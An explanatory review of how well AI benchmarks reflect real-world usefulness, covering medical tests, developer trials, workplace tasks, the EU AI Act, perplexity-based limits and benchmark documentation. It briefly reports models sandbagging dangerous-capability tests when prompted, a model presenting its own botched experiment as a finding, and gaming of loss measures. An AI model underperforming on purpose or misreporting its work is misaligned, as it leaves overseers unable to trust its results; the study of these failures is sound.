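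Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical benchmarks are largely arbitrary collections of licensing exam questions. Researchers nevertheless use them to claim that a model has clinical knowledge or reasons like a doctor. Drawing on psychological testing, Alaa and colleagues propose using real clinical data to check whether a benchmark represents clinical work, rather than assuming it does. They tried this on popular medical benchmarks and found significant gaps.

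Alaa and colleagues' proposal and Raman and colleagues' analysis fit together fairly well. Researchers can use hospital records to check whether exam questions resemble the cases doctors see, and whether models that do well on the questions also do well on the cases. But even a benchmark that passed these checks wouldn't show how a patient will respond to a chatbot, because hospital records don't contain that information.

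### Testing the assumptions before a launch

Raman and colleagues propose a staged procedure, modelled loosely on the phases of drug trials. A hospital would first compare the benchmark's documented assumptions with its own plans. It would then collect some real conversations, measure how much worse the model does on them, and improve the model or gather more data until the drop is acceptably small. Finally, it would decide which assumptions about people's behaviour matter most and test those in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

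Raman and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that checking the task assumptions takes only a few samples. That is true if the drop in accuracy is large. With 100 patient messages and an accuracy of 83%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect a fall from 95% accuracy. A five-point fall could easily go unnoticed, though it may matter a lot in medicine.

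Their formal definition also needs care. They define a task assumption as one that researchers can test by checking whether benchmark conversations and real ones have the same distribution. Real conversations will always differ somehow, if only because patients make more spelling mistakes, and a large enough sample will detect even harmless differences. The hospital needs to know whether the differences make the model's answers worse. Raman and colleagues' procedure measures this, so it is better than their definition.

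### Experienced programmers

Raman and colleagues think programming differs from medicine because developers can test code in isolation, and they write that evaluations in such fields "are representative of deployment". A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests otherwise. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they knew well, most from years of contributing.

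The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

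Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of about 62% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, was among the best at the time. But benchmarks like this count a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests, while the maintainers of a mature project also care about style, documentation and whether the change fits the rest of the code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they had to read the others before rejecting them.

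Checking time can turn a decent success rate into a loss. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, prompting and checking the AI takes *c* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *p*. If the programmer starts again whenever it isn't usable, the expected time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is shorter than *T* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, the expected time is 45 minutes if checking takes 15, but 65 minutes if it takes 35. A benchmark might give a fair estimate of *p* without telling anyone *c*. People who know their project thoroughly may also have a low *T*, which makes it harder for any assistant to help them.

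METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. In the original trial, programmers had taken about 19% more time with AI. Those who returned for the follow-up took an estimated 18% less, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither new estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR considered them unreliable. Many programmers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the follow-up likely underestimated the benefit. The 19% slowdown was good evidence against trusting either benchmark scores or programmers' impressions in early 2025, but it shouldn't be used to judge how much the models of late 2026 help programmers.

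### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested more recent models on the work of its own staff. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, testing AI on them, and retesting as models improve. The models failed all of his tasks, although he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

The group then expanded the idea by giving six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff marked the results by hand against the standards they apply to one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Staff would have rejected or sent back every result.

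The models showed poor judgement on some of the tasks. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to learn from, but designed one so crowded that it was hard to read. These mistakes were the models' own, since no user had confused them or ignored their advice. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

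Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), dated 17 November 2026 on Epoch AI's page *Kelly Hong*. Hong again found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short despite having the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

A task is finished only when the result meets every requirement, so the 65% from October doesn't mean that models could finish 65% of the tasks. If a task has *k* requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability *r*, it finishes the task with probability *r*ᵏ. With ten requirements, that is about 1% when *r* is 65%, 35% when it is 90%, and 74% when it is 97%. In practice, a model that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the others, so the real completion rates would be higher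 than these.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models must work through thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files from projects lasting several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. No model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. Self-contained questions don't test whether a model can find the right information among scattered files, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can.

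The same arithmetic means that progress can look slow and then become useful quite suddenly. In the example with ten requirements, raising the share of requirements met from 90% to 97% more than doubles the number of finished tasks, but someone watching only that share might think little had changed.

### Freelance projects and rising scores

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the results with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

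The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the July figure at 15.8%, and the difference is too small to matter. Fable 5 achieved that result, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The index has 240 projects, so the 95% interval around 15.8% is roughly ±5 points, but the rise since the launch is much too large to be due to chance.

This is the clearest evidence that usefulness has risen along with benchmark scores. Over the same period, models also improved on general indices and on tests of programming and professional tasks, and clients would now accept several times as much of the models' freelance work. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a February 2026 report, Epoch AI had expected progress on benchmarks of economically valuable work to correlate with practical value, but considered the tasks too self-contained to show that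 a model could take over a whole job.

Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that agents in the July round could operate graphical programs and had more than 30 professional applications, including the 3D program Blender. They also had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Running one of the 2025 models in the new set-up would show how much of the gain came from these changes. If much of it did, the original 2.5% understated what the models of the time could have done with better tools.

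Even Fable 5 failed on more than four out of five projects. But an automation rate counts a draft as a failure even if a professional could finish it in half the usual time, so it can understate how useful a model is as an assistant. Epoch AI's grading has the same limitation, and Hong and colleagues accept that failed results can still help if somebody checks and corrects them.

The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for comparing new models because it keeps the test difficult. But if testers always do this, AI will keep looking unable to do any of the work in their results, no matter how much of it people have already handed over.

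### What a field trial can't settle

A trial with real users is better evidence about those users than any exam score, but its results may not generalise to other people or tasks. METR's programmers were experts on their own projects, so the first result might not have applied, even in 2025, to a beginner or to someone starting a new program. Epoch AI's 11 tasks come from one research group, whose staff also decided what counts as good enough. The Oxford participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, so they couldn't check how the pain felt and had less reason to press the model for a clear answer. It is hard to know whether real patients would do better or worse.

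Trials also go out of date before researchers can publish them. The Oxford results appeared in 2026 but concern models from 2024, so the 34% can't be taken as the success rate of people using current chatbots. A comparison group also becomes harder to recruit as people get used to working with AI, which was a problem for METR's second trial. And a single overall result doesn't show what to fix. The Oxford trial's overall result shows that people did badly with the models, but the intermediate tests in Raman and colleagues' analysis were needed to show how much was lost at each stage.

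Benchmarks can help with some of this because they are quick to repeat. A developer could give a new model the first messages that patients wrote in the trial and find out within hours whether it still scores 12 points lower on them than on the doctors' versions. The developer couldn't retest the later steps this way, because what a patient writes next depends on what the model has just asked. A new model would need new conversations, and only people can show whether they would act on its advice.

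## Who relies on the scores: experiments on belief, interviews and legal texts

Critics often say that overused benchmarks create a false sense of capability or safety. Testing this claim requires evidence about what people believe. A misleading score does little harm if decision-makers already distrust it, but it can still do harm if a rule attaches consequences to it.

### Guessing what a model can do from one answer

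Many people judge a model by trying it on a few tasks and guessing how it would do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied those guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*. They asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from MMLU's 57 subjects and 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and the survey didn't name any model. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, for a total of 18,972 judgements.

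Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's estimate. People learn little about whether a model can add, for example, from seeing it answer a question about a TV sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and tested it on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would rank the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer was right.

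Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People start to doubt a model's knowledge of chemistry if it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but learn little about that knowledge if it gets the question right.

Inferring from one correct answer that the next will also be correct can fail with a language model, though it is a reasonable way to judge a person. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly answered a question about Hume's view of morality and then misjudged which of two actions was clearly wrong. It also solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

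Vafa and colleagues argue that these mistakes can make a better model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic problems and gets 100 right answers. A user who assumes that the second model can do all of maths gives it 100 problems in each of the three subjects and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second user has more right answers but a worse success rate, and is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

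To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's estimated expectations with the answers of eight models. Their measure for each question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer, *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* sets how much errors matter. They rescale the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. An *α* of 1 represents someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an *α* of 99 someone who wants to be 99% sure. The table shows three of the eight models, and higher is better.

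| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people overconfident.

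The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, right answers barely affect the figure, so it is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. On that reading, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The comparison uses 500 sampled pairs and BERT's predictions of what people would think, and the published table has no error bars. It is safer to conclude that people were too confident in every model on the questions it failed, and that GPT-4's greater ability didn't fix this. The models also date from 2023, and people have had a lot of practice with chatbots since then.

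### How practitioners use benchmarks

People who work with models professionally seem more sceptical. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a venture capitalist and a chief technology officer.

All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, such as to check whether a new version was better than the old one. In academic research, a better score was often enough, and one participant said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy jobs usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. The developer had also read through MMLU's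 questions and called them "awful".

A bad score had more influence than a good one. It could lead a team to look for a bug, or end a project, which one engineer called a "hammer blow". Giving bad scores more weight is a sensible way to use an imperfect test. Suppose a company is considering 100 models, of which ten would work in its product. All ten score above 70% on some benchmark, but so do 40 of the others. Rejecting every model below 70% halves the list without losing a suitable one, although only 20% of the remaining models are suitable.

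Another participant compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people. Many interviewees had built their own tests or had people try out the model. A researcher working on medical models said multiple-choice questions hadn't reflected how the models performed in clinical settings. The participants most satisfied with benchmarks worked on speech recognition, where the usual measure, the share of words a system gets wrong, is almost exactly what they care about.

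The interviews are modest evidence against the idea that professionals naively trust benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues recruited people through their networks, social media and recommendations from other participants, so those with strong opinions about benchmarks may have been more likely to take part. Sixteen of the 19 participants were men, which the researchers say limits how far the findings generalise. Participants may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. One participant, who tests models for safety, felt "very nervous" when people argued that a model was ready to launch because of a benchmark, so some colleagues must have been making that argument.

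### An experiment worth running

These studies show that people misjudge models, but they offer little direct evidence that published benchmark scores are the cause. The survey participants saw single answers, not scores. A score of 90% on MMLU summarizes thousands of answers, and it might make readers overconfident or remind them that the model gets one question in ten wrong. The interviews cover people who mostly know the weaknesses of benchmarks. METR's programmers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, but they were judging from their own experience with the tools.

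A randomised experiment could test whether a benchmark score changes what people expect of a model. Researchers could tell half of a group of hospital managers that a model had scored 90% on medical exam questions, give the other half no score, and ask everyone how often members of the public would identify a relevant condition with the model's help. They could then compare the guesses with the Oxford trial's result for its 2024 models, which was 34%. If the managers who were told the score guessed 80% and the others guessed 50%, the score would have increased the error by 30 percentage points.

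The question may matter less for MMLU each year, because developers of closed models now seldom highlight its scores. But a buyer in 2026 is more likely to see a score on a newer test, and that score could mislead in the same way.

### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

Laws can give benchmarks influence regardless of what people think of those benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues call the European Union's AI Act the most notable example. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

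Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Under its second paragraph, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure accuracy and robustness. The article doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so nobody can comply just by reporting an MMLU score. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

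Article 51 of the EU AI Act concerns general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, and has applied since 2 August 2025. It classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. Developers of models in this class have extra duties, such as evaluating and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

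Benchmarks therefore supplement a measure of computing power in the classification of models. This fairly cautious use avoids some of the problems of relying on one score. But although companies usually want high scores to attract customers, here a low score may help them avoid extra duties. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to sandbag, and both models did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The study showed that sandbagging is possible, but not that any company has used it to avoid regulation.

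### What the Joint Research Centre's review found

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks, and sorted the problems into nine groups. More than half of the studies came out in 2023 or later. Besides familiar problems such as contamination and weak construct validity, the groups include commercial pressure, tests that become standard because researchers keep citing them, and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

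One case in the review shows why a regulator might worry about a good score. A model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs accurately in X-ray images had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition and which were visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. Its score largely reflected patients who had already been treated, but a hospital would want it to find untreated patients.

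Another study in the review compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks doctors said they wanted AI to do. Most benchmarks didn't meet the doctors' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmarks. If a regulator required a benchmark score for one of those tasks, developers would have to report a score for a different task.

The review concludes that benchmarks are currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of giving policymakers the assurances they want. It also warns regulators against choosing benchmarks by how often researchers cite them, and calls for standard ways to assess whether a benchmark can be trusted for a practical purpose.

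This conclusion is reasonable, but the review can't show how common the problems are. The researchers started from well-cited critiques, followed citations to find more, and kept only papers that were mainly about the limitations of benchmarks. Such a collection will contain a lot of criticism whether most benchmarks are good or bad. The review is more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong.

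### How well common benchmarks cover the EU's risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much a regulator could learn about systemic risk from popular benchmarks. They used the AI Act's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. From its list of considerations, they took 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities (a model's behavioural tendencies), such as discriminatory bias.

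They then gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which capabilities and propensities each question tests. They left out GSM8K because mathematical precision has little direct relevance to safety. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model agreed with them well (*κ* = 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). These are some of the results:

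| What the questions test | All six benchmarks | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 106,680 | 88,648 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,058 | 27,816 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 29 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 16 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 4 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are the most convincing result because labelling errors could not plausibly explain them. Exam questions do not test whether a model can evade its supervisors. A developer who cited only these six benchmarks would have no evidence about several of the dangers that most concern regulators.

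The large numbers are less informative. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most MMLU questions count as tests of hallucination simply because a wrong answer is a false statement. But a model that picks the wrong date from four options may just not know the date, which is different from inventing a court case. They also estimate that 88% of the questions bear on the risk of "harmful manipulation", but most of these are again hallucination questions. Only 642 questions test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

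MMLU has 115,700 questions in the study but 15,908 in the MMLU paper. The most likely explanation is that the researchers downloaded a common version of the dataset that combines 15,858 MMLU questions with 99,842 training questions from other sources, which adds up to exactly 115,700. If so, about half of all the questions in the study aren't used to calculate MMLU scores. Removing them would change the percentages a good deal but not the zeros, since removing questions can't add coverage.

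Prandi and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers most often publicise can't support a claim of compliance on their own, and the evidence for that is good. Their study doesn't show that developers ignore the risks these benchmarks miss. It left out more specialised tests, such as WMDP's questions on dangerous knowledge, and they note that companies also commission outside evaluations, often confidential ones.

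### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss a different measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits on their own work. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI may become, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

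Log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is close to the quantity that Zhang and colleagues used to look for memorised GSM8K problems. However, researchers measure it on text the model hasn't seen in training, average over tokens instead of characters, and reverse the sign, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on its own source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). With natural logarithms, this means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to stopping at agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

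Perplexity has advantages over an exam like MMLU. It needs no answer options or answer key, and it doesn't depend on anyone guessing which abilities will matter next. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Because researchers can measure it before the later stages of training, it could also give an early warning.

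The number still depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first splits the document into 1,500 tokens and the second into 2,000, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.60, so only the second would be past a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. Choosing the text is harder, because other companies can't test their models on OpenAI's private code, and any text that everyone can use may end up in training data.

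In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply from 凤凰网, describes them.

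Loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's figures support this criticism. Few people would call GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, similarly capable, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that they have similar perplexity.

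Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, since a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model and would give up almost nothing by doing so. For example, it might hold back some source code until after pretraining, when the loss has already been measured. This is the sandbagging problem again, which arises whenever a good result has unwelcome consequences. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

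Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and Kaplan wants to keep loss and add other measurements to it. Kaplan's first objection also relies on a composite capability score, so anyone who rejects all such scores can't use the objection to show that loss misses something. Still, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, and much harder to explain away than a one-point lead on MMLU.

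凤凰网 reports that Kaplan suggests tracking overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on the last two in the six benchmarks they examined, so developers would need quite different tests to set limits on those abilities.

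## Publishing a benchmark's scope with its scores

One proposed way to keep people from reading benchmark scores too broadly is to publish every score with a scope statement, a short description of what the score does and doesn't show. Researchers have designed several templates for these statements, which are usually called cards. The templates differ in who fills them in and whether they describe a model, a benchmark or an intended use.

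### From model cards to benchmark cards

The idea of publishing a scope began with models, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a card of one or two pages. One section of the card lists intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. The researchers modelled the out-of-scope list on warning labels for food and toys. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, they wrote that it isn't suitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked. In another card, they recommended a program that rates the toxicity of comments for helping human moderators, but not for fully automated moderation.

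Warnings about unsuitable uses are fairly easy to write for a program that does one job. People use language models for thousands of jobs, so no developer could list all the unsuitable ones. A benchmark's scope is easier to describe because its questions are fixed.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly et al., 2024) adapts the model card to benchmarks. A benchmark's developers fill in the card, ideally while developing the benchmark, and the same card applies to every model tested on it. The table lists the template's fields, with some entries from the sample card for BBQ, a bias benchmark in which models answer questions about short passages.

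| Part of the card | Fields | From the BBQ card |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark details | Name, overview, data type, domains, languages, similar benchmarks, resources | Text in English |
| Purpose and users | Goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses | Out of scope: "Deploying models without addressing biases" |
| Data | Source, size, format, annotation | 58,492 examples from hand-written templates |
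| Methodology | Methods, metrics, calculation, interpretation, baseline results, validation | Higher accuracy means better performance |
| Targeted risks | Risk categories, demographic analysis, potential harm | Harmful stereotypes |
| Ethics and law | Privacy, licensing, consent, compliance | Synthetic data, no personal information |

A card can be complete and still omit the most important limit. The out-of-scope entry on BBQ's card gives advice on releasing models, not on interpreting scores. The interpretation entry is worse, because a reader could easily take "better performance" to mean less bias, when BBQ accuracy largely tracks reasoning ability. Much of the evidence for this link to reasoning came out after the card, so cards need updating as researchers learn more about a test.

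Raman and colleagues use the same name, BenchmarkCards, for a separate 2026 template for healthcare. The benchmark's designers fill in a few factual questions once, and anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark then checks those answers against their own setting. In their example, the benchmark is the Oxford team's test of the models alone, and the setting is patients using a model as a medical assistant.

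| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Doctors with 24 years of experience on average | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No, there is a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
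| What outcome does the test measure? | How often the model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | No, the real outcome also depends on what patients do |

Each "no" is something to test before a launch. The benchmark's designers only have to describe their own test and don't have to guess how others might use it.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that a model's developer summarise all its evaluation results on a card at release. The card covers the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark's score with its metric and prompting method, safety results, and risk assessments by outsiders. It has no field for out-of-scope uses, although it can link to a benchmark's own card. The researchers tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents and found many gaps. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't find out how Google had prompted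 the model to get its benchmark scores. The report on OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, gave only an average over six safety datasets, which could hide a bad result on any of them.

The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on developers. Its software gathers published results and documentation, and a language model drafts much of the description of each benchmark. By default, readers see a plain-language summary with notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a scope statement that people can already use.

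### How well documented are benchmarks now?

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, compared with the eight recommendations in Bean and colleagues' checklist. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully following a practice, 10 for partly following it, 5 for only acknowledging it and 0 otherwise. At least two researchers rated each benchmark and then agreed on a score.

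Documentation scores averaged 10.1 points, just above the 10 that the researchers consider reasonably good. MMLU scored lowest on documentation and lowest overall, with 5.5 points compared to GPQA's 11.0. GSM8K had the eighth-lowest documentation score. Developers often reported MMLU and GPQA results together without mentioning the difference in quality.

BetterBench's documentation score is only loosely related to scope, though. It gives equal weight to code comments, installation instructions, licences and limitations, so a benchmark with tidy code could do well even if its authors say little about what a score means. BetterBench puts the most relevant practice, explaining how people should and shouldn't interpret the score, under design instead. MMLU came last on design too, and GSM8K third from last. The study doesn't assess whether any benchmark measures what its authors say it measures.

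BenchRisk starts from the ways a benchmark can mislead somebody who has to make a decision. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 such failure modes, along with 196 ways to mitigate them. Each failure mode has a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a likelihood *l* that starts at 1, and a benchmark earns points for reducing the risk:

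points = *s* × *l* before mitigation − *s* × *l* after mitigation.

For example, developers may rerun a benchmark until they get a good score, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting how often they can run it cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points for the reduction. On the final scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, MMLU averages 40 and GSM8K averages 31.

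Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks do nothing to address the risk of defining a task too broadly for the questions to cover. McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark could do well on this point by limiting its stated scope to what its questions cover. They also found that documentation usually serves researchers well but neither supports nor disclaims the use of scores for real-world decisions. These findings are good support for scope statements, which could fill this gap without any new questions.

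The exact BenchRisk scores deserve less trust because they depend on expert estimates of severity and likelihood. When five people separately scored BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations (*κ* = 0.53). The top-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, also shares at least one author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and BetterBench's. MMLU ranks last in BetterBench but near the middle in BenchRisk. The two systems assess different things, so a benchmark's "quality" depends a lot on which one a reader consults.

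The largest audit, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The median benchmark had only three of the template's 28 fields filled in (10.7%). However, the audit's software found a matching benchmark description for only 211 of the 635, so the median benchmark was probably one without a description. The figure therefore partly reflects how much the software could collect, and the benchmarks may be better documented elsewhere.

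### Why some researchers also want item-level results

A scope statement can list only the defects that somebody has found. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish each question, the exact test conditions, the model's response and its score, so that others can look for more defects. The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

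One use of such data is to check whether an item separates strong models from weak ones. If *x*ᵢ is a model's mark on item *i*, the item's discrimination is

*r*ᵢ = correlation between *x*ᵢ and Σ*x*ⱼ over all the other items *j*,

calculated across models. In a sample of 567 MMLU items taken by 66 older models, one item had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest usually got it right. Others were near zero or negative. A negative value means that stronger models do *worse* on the item, which could be a sign of a wrong answer in the key.

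Item-level data can also show that a test measures something its developers didn't intend. In one set of deduction puzzles, bAbI Task 15, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. Researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right. The groups largely matched the answers: all 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another. Some models apparently favoured certain animals regardless of the logic. The test's developers could have written "measures basic deduction" on its card in good faith, unaware of this problem.

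The same methods can provide evidence that a benchmark measures what it was designed to measure. MMLU-Pro's items seemed to group more by the kind of thinking they require than by subject, which fits its intended purpose of testing reasoning. This evidence is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the group descriptions, which the researchers then revised.

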